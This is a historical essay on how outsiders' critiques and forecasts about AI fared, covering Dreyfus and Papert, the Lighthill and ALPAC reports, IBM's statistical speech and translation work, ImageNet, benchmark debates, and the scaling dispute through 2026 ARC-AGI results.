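He began with Dreyfus's errors of fact, one of which undermined the classification. To explain why draughts belonged in a different class from chess, Dreyfus wrote that a draughts program can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. A draughts player has about seven legal moves on average. Even with only five, there would be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, different sequences of twenty moves. A computer that examined one sequence every microsecond would take three years to choose a single move. If Dreyfus meant only that a program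 can occasionally follow a forced sequence that far, the same is true in chess, so this would not distinguish the two games.

Papert also showed that Dreyfus had quoted people unfairly. Dreyfus cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that chess programs could match textbook play into the middle game, but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when the programs went wrong, they went very wrong. Dreyfus accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of hiding their program's failures, yet a few pages later he quoted their published verdict that it was mediocre. This cleared Simon of dishonesty, but Papert did not try to defend the forecast, which had expired two months before the date on his memo.

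Papert also complained that Dreyfus's sources were old. Most of the programs he discussed came from the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*. Someone who reads only about a field's first experiments will see early success followed by nothing. Papert listed newer work by researchers who lived within ten miles of Dreyfus. Daniel Bobrow's program solved algebra problems stated in English, and Adolfo Guzman's divided a drawing of piled-up blocks into separate objects by combining clues that were ambiguous on their own. The complaint is fairer against the 1967 articles than against the original paper, since some of the work Papert had in mind came after 1965.

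Papert's best argument was that Dreyfus treated the failure of one algorithm, often the only one he could think of, as proof that no algorithm would work. He answered the circle of word and context with a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Neither equation alone is enough to find x or y, but anyone who knows school algebra can solve them together and get x = 100 and y = 1. So two unknowns can depend on each other without trapping a program in a circle. The example showed that Dreyfus had not proved it impossible for a program to understand the sentence about the pen. It did not give Papert such a program, and he acknowledged that ambiguity in ordinary language was a serious practical problem.

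Papert found another fallacy in Dreyfus's passage about horse racing. Dreyfus had written that the result of a race might depend on whether a horse was allergic to goldenrod or a jockey had quarrelled with the owner. Because such factors are endless, he argued, a program that ignores some of them will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that every human gambler also ignores some of them and will sometimes do worse than another gambler.

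Finally, Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s. Papert asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times their capacity might do. He complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". None of the experiments had taken as much programming effort as creating a new programming language, so their failure was little evidence of what a serious effort could achieve.

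### Where argument turned into boundary-work

All these objections would apply equally to an anonymous paper, but other passages in Papert's memo depend on who Dreyfus was. Papert wrote that his maiden aunt Agatha and the taxi driver held the same opinions and expressed them just as well. He presented the dispute as metaphysicians intruding on engineering, and mentioned that Oettinger had called Dreyfus's analysis "penetrating" only to wonder what Oettinger could have meant.

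The section on the "amateur scientist syndrome" mixes the two. Dreyfus had noticed that MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block, and thought this a bad sign for robots that would have to play ping-pong. Papert explained that the researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made programs easier to write and modify, and that different equipment would cut the time to a fraction of a second. This was a good answer, but Papert also presented the mistake as a symptom of being an amateur, which invites readers to discount whatever else an amateur says. Gieryn calls this kind of move expulsion.

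Papert made similar use of a chess game. He arranged for Dreyfus to play a much stronger chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game with only Dreyfus's own phrase as comment: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus objected that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. He was right about that sentence, but the game still counted against him because he had also written that significant progress in chess would need a new kind of computer, and Greenblatt had made considerable progress with an ordinary one. The defeat could not show that Dreyfus was unfit to judge AI, because skill at chess does not make someone better at predicting what computers will do.

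Dreyfus also did boundary-work, placing the whole field of AI outside science by comparing it to alchemy. He wrote that its researchers were "hypnotized" and that their optimism bordered on self-delusion. He had good evidence that they were behind schedule, but being behind schedule does not make a field a pseudoscience.

### How the claims turned out

Simon missed the deadline on all four predictions. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, thirty years after his deadline. Computers have since proved important new theorems, also decades late. The prediction about music had no agreed test, and most theories in psychology still do not take the form of programs.

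Dreyfus was right that symbolic AI was in trouble, although Papert was right that chess programs had not stagnated. In the 1970s, MIT researchers wrote programs for "microworlds", such as a table of toy blocks, and hoped to combine them into something like general understanding. They failed because even simple situations depended on a mass of common sense that nobody managed to write down. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart recalled that Minsky had once expected most of the problem of creating AI to be solved within a generation, but in 1982 told a reporter that it was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. They also quoted Newell's admission that AI researchers had never engaged with Dreyfus's central objection, that nobody could break the context of human action down into discrete elements.

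Dreyfus was wrong about the limits of digital computers, and Papert was right to ask about much larger ones. Deep Blue relied on counting out on an enormous scale, examining around 200 million positions a second. It did not need to zero in as people do, so Dreyfus may well have described human players correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion about machines.

Dreyfus's claims about ordinary language are harder to judge. In 2026 AI systems on digital computers translate fluently, hold conversations and easily handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's. Dreyfus had classed these abilities as beyond such machines. But the systems are neural networks that learned from vast amounts of text, and nobody gave them explicit rules for what words mean in context. Dreyfus was right that programmers would not produce these abilities by writing out facts and rules, but wrong to assume that a digital computer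 could work in no other practical way. He had conceded that a digital computer could simulate a brain, but considered only an exact simulation of its physics and chemistry. *Alchemy* does not mention the much cruder networks that Rosenblatt had been simulating on a digital computer since 1958.

Papert missed the same possibility. He described two kinds of extremist: those who agreed with Dreyfus, and the "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines. He thought intelligence came from a large body of knowledge and definable operations on it, and that building these would take many programmers and a lot of money. Today's systems are large, expensive and full of knowledge, but they acquired most of that knowledge by learning, as the romantics had hoped.

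By 1988 neural networks had revived, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed them cautiously. They thought Rosenblatt's doubts about formalising the world had proved correct, and they liked that networks could be built without assuming that every subject has a theory behind it. But they wrote that the approach might just be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They worried about generalisation, because any set of training examples fits many different rules, and a network needs some way of selecting the ones that people find reasonable. If the designer builds that in, they argued, the intelligence is the designer's and will not carry over to new situations. They suggested that a network might need human needs and emotions and a humanlike body before it could generalise as people do. Current systems generalise across a wide range of subjects without a humanlike body, so the brothers were too pessimistic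 on this point, though they had raised it only as a possibility.

### Was it reasonable to ignore him?

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined Dreyfus's case and four others in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They called his predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965 and thought he was often right for the right reasons, especially about ambiguity. In their view, his main mistake was to push his conclusions to extremes, and they rejected his later statement that he had never called AI's goals impossible. They also quoted the writer Daniel Crevier, who thought researchers might have acted on some of Dreyfus's points much earlier if he had been less aggressive.

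Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless thought that a reader in 1965 had good reason to doubt Dreyfus. He had no training in AI, he contradicted the people who did, and philosophers had so far contributed little to the field apart from logic. They suggest only that researchers in 1965 should have accepted that he might be partly right and watched to see whether the cycle of success, excitement and disappointment continued.

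This is fair to the researchers but understates the evidence they had. Armstrong and colleagues say that Dreyfus's claims about human and machine thinking rested mainly on his own judgement. That is true of his claim about permanent limits, which Papert was entitled to reject. But his claim that progress had slowed rested on Newell, Oettinger and Bar-Hillel, whose expertise nobody questioned. Papert answered it with examples from a few narrow tasks, and also dismissed it because Dreyfus's philosophy was weak.

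### An outsider with official backing

Dreyfus could only try to persuade people, but Britain's Science Research Council asked another outsider, Sir James Lighthill, for his opinion because it had to decide which AI projects to fund. Lighthill was a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) described his report as the view of a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. John McCarthy, who helped found the field, remarked in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers.

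Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading handwriting or translating. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, the "bridge" between them, was building robots, which he defined as any device or program that imitated human abilities without a practical purpose. He found respectable though disappointing work in A and C and very little of value in B. He blamed the disappointment mainly on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows so fast that programs with general methods soon bog down. Programs did well only when people had built in detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. The best chess programs had reached the standard of an "experienced amateur", but a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

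This overlaps with Dreyfus's diagnosis, but Lighthill was the more careful forecaster. He reported that those who had studied the work generally thought broad systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and he set no limit on what might come later. He also doubted colleagues who had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he proved right on both points.

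Lighthill also did boundary-work, and it was more consequential than Papert's jokes about his aunt. He argued that without a successful bridge between automation and brain modelling, automation belonged with computer science and control engineering, and brain modelling with biology and psychology. On that view, AI was hardly a field and had no claim to its own funding. He also speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth, though he called the idea highly uncertain.

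AI researchers had a chance to respond in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which included comments by four other academics, among them Donald Michie, a leader of AI research at Edinburgh. But British support for AI shrank afterward. Dreyfus had more detailed arguments and had studied the programs more closely, yet Lighthill, a self-described lay person who had spent two months on the subject, had far more influence on what researchers could afford to do.

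## How statistical methods and deep learning won acceptance

Six years before Lighthill's report, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) made a similar inquiry into machine translation in the United States. The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for the research for about a decade and wanted advice on whether to continue. ALPAC was less of an outsider than Lighthill. Its chairman, John Pierce, was a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories and not a linguist, but several members were linguists, and another was Oettinger, whom Dreyfus had quoted on translation.

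ALPAC's verdict on machine translation and Pierce's harsher one on speech recognition discouraged work in both fields for years. A group led by an information theorist then revived them with statistical methods that many language specialists thought misguided. Neural networks later had a similar revival in computer vision. Both approaches won acceptance largely by doing well on the same tests as their rivals.

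### Two discouraging verdicts

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as translation without human help, and found that nobody could do it for general scientific text. After eight years of work, a team at Georgetown University still needed people to correct the machine's output, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. One system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". In a test with physics papers, readers of uncorrected machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. There was also little need for the machines. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

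The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, but it did not call the goal impossible and thought researchers should press on "in the name of science". Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. According to Liberman's *Fred Jelinek* (2010), the government stopped funding machine translation anyway. The field was already shrinking. Nelson (1967) noted in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects, and that the report might give the subject "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Thirty years after the report, Hutchins (1996) found that people often forgot or misunderstood what the committee had written.

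ALPAC's forecast was sound on the evidence of 1966, but its advice on who should evaluate proposals worked out less well. It listed statistics among the subjects worth supporting, but wanted the evaluators to be people "competent to judge modern linguistic work", and many such people later dismissed the statistical method that succeeded.

In a 1969 letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America, "Whither Speech Recognition?", Pierce wrote that most speech recognition researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways. He called their work "an experience, not an experiment", because nobody learned anything definite from it. He also argued that no machine could take general dictation without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English, because listeners hear only part of what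 people say and guess the rest. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises Pierce's example of a noisy train, where native speakers can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners cannot.

Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years, until a researcher sent by the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it. Liberman thinks Pierce's letter did more damage than the ALPAC report, since most American researchers kept to very limited problems or stayed out of the field. This may overstate its effect, because the Pentagon's ARPA began a six-year speech programme in 1971. Pierce's complaint that experiments were uninformative was fair, and researchers could answer it by running better ones. His claim about what a machine would need was weaker, and open to the same objection as Dreyfus's claim about chess.

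### The noisy channel

Frederick Jelinek had a doctorate in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. As a student at MIT he sat in on lectures by the linguist Noam Chomsky and thought of changing subjects, but his adviser told him to finish his doctorate first. In 1972 he went to IBM for the summer and ended up leading its new speech group. He recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that IBM had feared its customers would one day need no more computing power, and hoped that speech recognition would use a lot of it. Only four of the group's early members knew anything about speech. Three linguists joined temporarily, then returned to their own department.

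Statistical models of language had a poor reputation at the time. In 1957 Chomsky had observed that probably neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English. He argued that any statistical model would therefore treat them as equally remote from English, although only the first is grammatical. In the late 1970s an MIT student told Liberman that a professor in the university's AI laboratory had advised, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

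Jelinek's group treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. The speaker chooses a string of words W, and the voice and the microphone turn it into an acoustic signal A. The recogniser receives only A and must find the most probable W. By Bayes' rule:

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate W, so the recogniser can ignore it and choose the W with the largest value of

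P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability of this signal if the speaker said W. The second, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say W.

The recogniser might have to choose between "I scream" and "ice cream", which sound almost the same. In an invented collection of text, "I" makes up 10,000 of every million words and "scream" follows it one time in 10,000, so the pair has a probability of one in a million. "Ice" makes up 100 of every million words, but "cream" follows it 30 per cent of the time, so that pair has a probability of 30 in a million.

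| Candidate | Acoustic model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I scream | 0.03 | 1 in a million | 0.03 in a million |
| ice cream | 0.02 | 30 in a million | 0.6 in a million |

The signal fits "I scream" slightly better, but "ice cream" is 20 times more probable overall.

IBM's language model predicted each word from the two before it, using counts of three-word sequences in a large body of text. Many perfectly good sequences never appeared in that text, and a probability of zero would have made the recogniser reject them whenever someone said them. The group therefore blended three frequencies:

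P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Here f is how often w₃ occurred in the text after both earlier words, after the last one only, or anywhere. The weights λ add up to 1, and the group chose them to give the best predictions. A model that blends frequencies this way can give different probabilities to two sentences that have never occurred, which removes the basis of Chomsky's argument. It also does a crude version of the guessing that Pierce described, by counting words and without understanding the conversation.

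The group set out to recognise sentences from IBM's office correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. By 1984 it had a system that ran almost as fast as people speak, but speakers had to pause between words, and the group had to train the system separately for each speaker.

### From speech to translation

In 1987 the group began to apply the same formula to translation. The program treats a French sentence F as if it were an English sentence E that a noisy channel had turned into French, and searches for the E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E). For "maison bleue", the translation model, P(F | E), might score "house blue" and "blue house" about equally, but the language model, P(E), would score "blue house" much higher. The group estimated the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. None of its members spoke French when they started,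 so several took a two-week course.

They submitted their first results to COLING, the computational linguistics conference, in 1988. An anonymous reviewer replied that the statistical approach dated from 1949 and that everyone had recognised it as mistaken by 1950. The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that the paper was beyond the scope of the conference. In Gieryn's terms, this was expulsion. An idea that failed in 1950 was worth reconsidering once computers were far more powerful and large bilingual texts were available. In the part of the review that Jelinek quoted, however, the reviewer does not discuss the results.

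Soon after the rejection, in 1990, the journal Computational Linguistics published the group's translation method, and the Association for Computational Linguistics invited Jelinek to give a keynote.

### Common data and common scores

Before the late 1980s, speech recognition researchers had no agreed way to tell whose system was better. ARPA had declared its speech programme a success because it met its goals, but Jelinek did not think the task had been hard. He measured difficulty by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a recogniser must choose between at each step, while ARPA's researchers used a different measure. ARPA's test sentences had a perplexity of about 2, compared with 7 for IBM's first task.

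In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that reviewers gave high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to the rest. Researchers also tended to tell their funders that they had solved one problem and then ask for money to tackle a harder one. When Kenneth Church was working on programs that label words by part of speech, colleagues told him that the field had already solved that problem and the rest of syntax. In 1988 he nervously presented a labelling method that actually worked, and the audience was pleased.

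Charles Wayne started a new speech programme in 1986 at the same agency, by then called DARPA. He gave every team the same recordings to train on and a fixed task, and scored all their systems automatically with a measure set in advance. The usual measure in speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / number of words actually spoken

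If someone says "we sell ice cream" and the system types "we sell I scream", two of the four words are wrong, so the error rate is 50 per cent. To keep a test blind, the organisers withhold the correct answers until the teams have submitted theirs.

According to Liberman, DARPA's main motive for the testing was at first to convince sceptics that it would not be paying for what Pierce had called glamour and deceit. Many researchers complained that the constant tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the tests let small groups take part without collecting their own data, and they recorded gradual progress that justified steady funding. They also brought rival schools together. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore, who had worked with formal grammars, recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure that Jelinek's approach "could not possibly be useful".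 About five years later, he was meeting Jelinek often at DARPA's events.

Few computational linguistics papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but most did ten years later. In 2010, Liberman wrote that many small improvements had made speech recognition and machine translation workable for many purposes without any major breakthrough. Evaluation tests made the improvement in statistical methods hard for opponents to ignore, but they were not the only reason these methods succeeded. More text and faster computers would have helped the methods under any system of judging.

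### The ImageNet contest of 2012

Neural networks revived in the 1980s but were out of favour again in the 2000s. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton later wrote that convolutional networks had been "largely forsaken by the mainstream computer vision and machine-learning communities" until 2012. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so it can detect a pattern wherever it appears. They had spent years defending such networks and were not neutral observers, but the entries to the field's largest contest support their account. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), which quotes their remark, counts no deep learning entries in 2010 or 2011 and only one in 2012.

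The contest used part of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people had labelled by hand. As *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes, teams trained their programs on more than a million images in 1,000 categories, then ran them on new images whose labels the organisers kept secret. They sent their answers to a server and learned the results when the competition ended. A program could make five guesses for each image, and it made an error if none matched the correct label.

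Most of the leading teams used hand-designed features, such as descriptions of the edges and colours in small patches of an image. They summarised these in a long list of numbers and trained a fairly simple classifier on it. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, instead trained a convolutional network on the raw pixels. It had 60 million adjustable parameters, and training took about a week on two graphics processors. To stop the network from memorising its training images, they used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

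ImageNet (2012) reported an error rate of 16.4 per cent for the Toronto network and 15.3 per cent for a version trained on extra images. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 per cent. The best entry in 2011 had 25.8 per cent on a slightly different set of categories, so the error rate of the established methods had barely changed in a year. ImageNet's later analysis found that the network beat the Tokyo entry in nearly all categories, so its lead was not due to luck on a few easy ones.

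The winning error rates below come from Russakovsky and colleagues up to 2013 and from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) after that.

| Year | Winner | Error with five guesses | Neural network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | No |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | No |
| 2012 | Toronto | 16.4% | Yes |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Yes |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | Yes |
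| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | Yes |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | Yes |

A trained person makes errors on about 5 per cent of the images. Vision researchers changed their methods quickly. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used convolutional networks, and by 2014 almost all did. An Oxford group that had relied on hand-designed features in 2012 used a neural network in 2014 and finished close behind the winner.

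### Why this test persuaded people

Neural networks had won contests before. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) reports that in 2011 his team's network made half as many errors as people in recognising traffic signs, and a sixth as many as the best non-neural method. In 2012 his team also won contests in finding dividing cells in breast cancer images and tracing the outlines of neurons. These wins did not persuade the field, probably because the tasks were narrow and specialists could regard each as a special case. ImageNet, by contrast, covered a thousand kinds of object, and leading vision groups had already entered it with their own methods.

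Those groups had accepted the rules before anyone knew who would benefit, so they could not easily reject the result when a rival won. They also did not need to trust Hinton's judgement or admire his theory, because the organisers had scored his entry the same way as theirs. A score also keeps more of its meaning than a theoretical argument does when it reaches people outside the core-set. Rosenblatt and his critics had no such common test in the 1960s, when money and reputation counted for more.

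A contest can compare rival methods only if the researchers behind them take part. DARPA could make them take part because it paid for the research, and ImageNet's organisers offered a data set that vision researchers wanted to use anyway. A contest also needs a task that programs can attempt now, so it cannot settle a forecast about what AI will do in ten years.

### The case against benchmarks

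A benchmark, or standard test, is never completely neutral. ImageNet's training set was enormous for its time. An earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had about 20,000 images in 20 categories, and a network with 60 million parameters would probably have done much worse with so few examples. By building a very large data set, ImageNet's organisers favoured methods that could learn from one, though they had not set out to help neural networks.

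Benchmarks also reward whatever the scorer can count. Church and Hestness give the example of a picture that a program might reasonably label "cap", "hat" or "green hat", though the answer key accepts only one label. They describe a large gap between how well systems perform in academic contests and how well they do the jobs sponsors need done. They also complain that the research literature is becoming "a giant leaderboard", in which reviewers care more about a high score than an explanation of why a method works.

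Judging papers by their scores can entrench the winning approach, since a new one usually scores badly at first and reviewers who look only at scores will reject it. Church had helped to bring statistical methods back in the 1990s, when he and his allies wanted only "a seat at the table". By 2011 he wrote that they had succeeded so well that there was little room left for anything else. His complaint deserves extra weight because he was criticising a system that had benefited him.

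Church and Hestness still think the field is better off with evaluation, because they remember the alternative as deference to famous or highly paid people. A contrarian can beat a high score by building a better system, but may never persuade a reviewer who thinks that counting is not science. Later results suggest that methods that win on benchmarks do not stay ahead forever. Neural networks overtook the statistical translation systems descended from IBM's on the same kind of scored test that had helped those systems win acceptance.

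Some of the faults can also be fixed. Organisers can accept several correct answers, test a system on many different tasks, and replace a benchmark once it is no longer useful for distinguishing between systems. ImageNet's organisers ended the classification contest after 2017, and later researchers built new public tests such as ARC-AGI to measure abilities they thought existing benchmarks missed. It is harder for such changes to help a research programme that cannot yet compete on any test. That programme needs funders who will support it for some years without a good score, as IBM supported Jelinek.

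## The dispute over scaling

Scaling means improving AI systems by using more computation, data and parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. OpenAI was as patient with scaling as IBM had been with Jelinek. In 2020 it spent about $5 million training GPT-3, a network that predicts text, and many researchers thought this a waste. By 2026 scaling was a working assumption at the leading laboratories, although large majorities of researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2025 had doubted that it would be enough.

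### The hypothesis and the scaling laws

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and institutional outsider, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience on a large enough scale. On this view, networks will keep getting more intelligent as computation gets cheaper, without anyone having to design special machinery for grammar or reasoning. This goes well beyond the claim that bigger networks work better, which few people disputed.

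Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), had made a related argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that general methods that exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". His examples included chess and speech recognition, where researchers who built human knowledge into their systems had lost to those who relied on search or learning.

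The best early evidence came from scaling laws, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published for language models in 2020. They measured a network's loss, which is lower when the network gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Loss fell along a smooth curve called a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Similar laws hold for data and parameters, provided that nothing else is in short supply.

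Suppose α is 0.05 and a network starts with a loss of 3. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The table also gives each loss as perplexity, Jelinek's count of equally likely next words.

| Training computation | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 10 times as much | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.12 | 8.4 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 1.50 | 4.5 |

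An enthusiast could point out that the improvement is predictable and does not stop. A sceptic could reply that halving the loss takes a million times as much computation. The formula also does not predict what a network with a loss of 1.5 will be able to do.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. Branwen had expected the gains to fade at around 100 billion, but the loss continued to follow the scaling curve. GPT-3 could also learn a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt, an ability the scaling laws had not predicted.

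The reception was still cool. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalled that the consensus had been "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", because such a large increase in size had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. Some sceptics accepted the scaling curve but doubted that lower loss would bring new abilities. The LessWrong forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* forecast that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The doubt was reasonable, since nobody had a formula for predicting ability from loss, but it turned out to be wrong about the systems that followed.

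Branwen did boundary-work too, writing that AI researchers had no coherent model of progress and cared mainly about staying respectable, so their comments on AI risk were "meaningless". GPT-3's success was evidence for one theory of progress, but not for any claim about the motives of people who doubted that theory. Branwen also wrongly thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race. Rosenblatt had needed government grants, but companies could pay for larger networks themselves, so sceptical academics could not stop the experiment.

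### What researchers believed, and what they thought others believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey, but the published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 were about 5 per cent of all the people who met that criterion. They were mostly academics, and Americans were over-represented.

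One survey question asked researchers whether, given the computing power and data "that could come to exist this century", "scaled-up implementations of established ..." would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17 per cent agreed, but the researchers guessed, on average, that 47 per cent of their colleagues would. This was the survey's largest gap between actual and predicted agreement.

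A researcher who doubted scaling in 2022 belonged to a large majority but probably thought the field was evenly split. Michael and colleagues warn that mistakes like this can lead young researchers to avoid a subject because they wrongly believe their colleagues don't value it. Such mistakes also make it hard to say who is a contrarian, since believers in the strong claim about scaling were a small minority but their colleagues did not see them as one.

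The statement that 17 per cent accepted covered "any important" problem, so a person could reject it and still expect a lot from larger models. In the same survey, 57 per cent agreed that recent large-scale systems were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure. Later progress has counted against that view, since today's leading systems have no such representations built in.

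The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. Of those who answered the question, 76 per cent said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. But respondents chose which subjects to answer questions on, and for example only 31 per cent answered those on robots and embodiment. The 76 per cent figure may therefore be based on far fewer than 475 answers, perhaps from the people with the strongest opinions.

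Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as being about large language models, but the question covered all current approaches, which by 2025 included training models to reason. The article also quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the AAAI report, as saying that gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4. Progress over the next eighteen months made "incremental" look like a poor description.

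### Diminishing returns and the mathematics forecast

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has been the best-known critic of scaling. Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI despite about half a trillion dollars of investment. He told Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'* that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". When GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, Lichtenberg (2025) wrote in *'It's almost tragic'* that the backlash was validating Marcus.

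A power law guarantees diminishing returns in one sense, because each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by less than the one before. Marcus also predicted what the systems could do, and mathematics soon became a hard test of that prediction.

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would make dramatic progress in mathematics. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). A year later, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, and by October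 AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

Schmidt was right and Marcus was wrong, but doubt was normal in 2025. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of that kind. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had put the chance at 7 per cent by the end of 2027. He suspected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Marcus could have defended a low probability on similar grounds, but "pure fantasy" implies no chance at all. Schmidt's success is limited evidence of his judgement, because it was a single forecast and he had a commercial interest in AI.

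### Chollet's public test

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected to scaling on different grounds. He argued in 2019 that a high score on a familiar task shows skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, whereas intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. To measure that ability, he published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

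People find the puzzles manageable. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private puzzles in the first version. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games without instructions, so the player must discover the goal as well as the rules.

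The scores below come from Chollet and colleagues' May 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2 and from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. For November 2026, they come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who published them.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% |
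| March 2026 | Leading models | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | under 1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 79% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | 100% |

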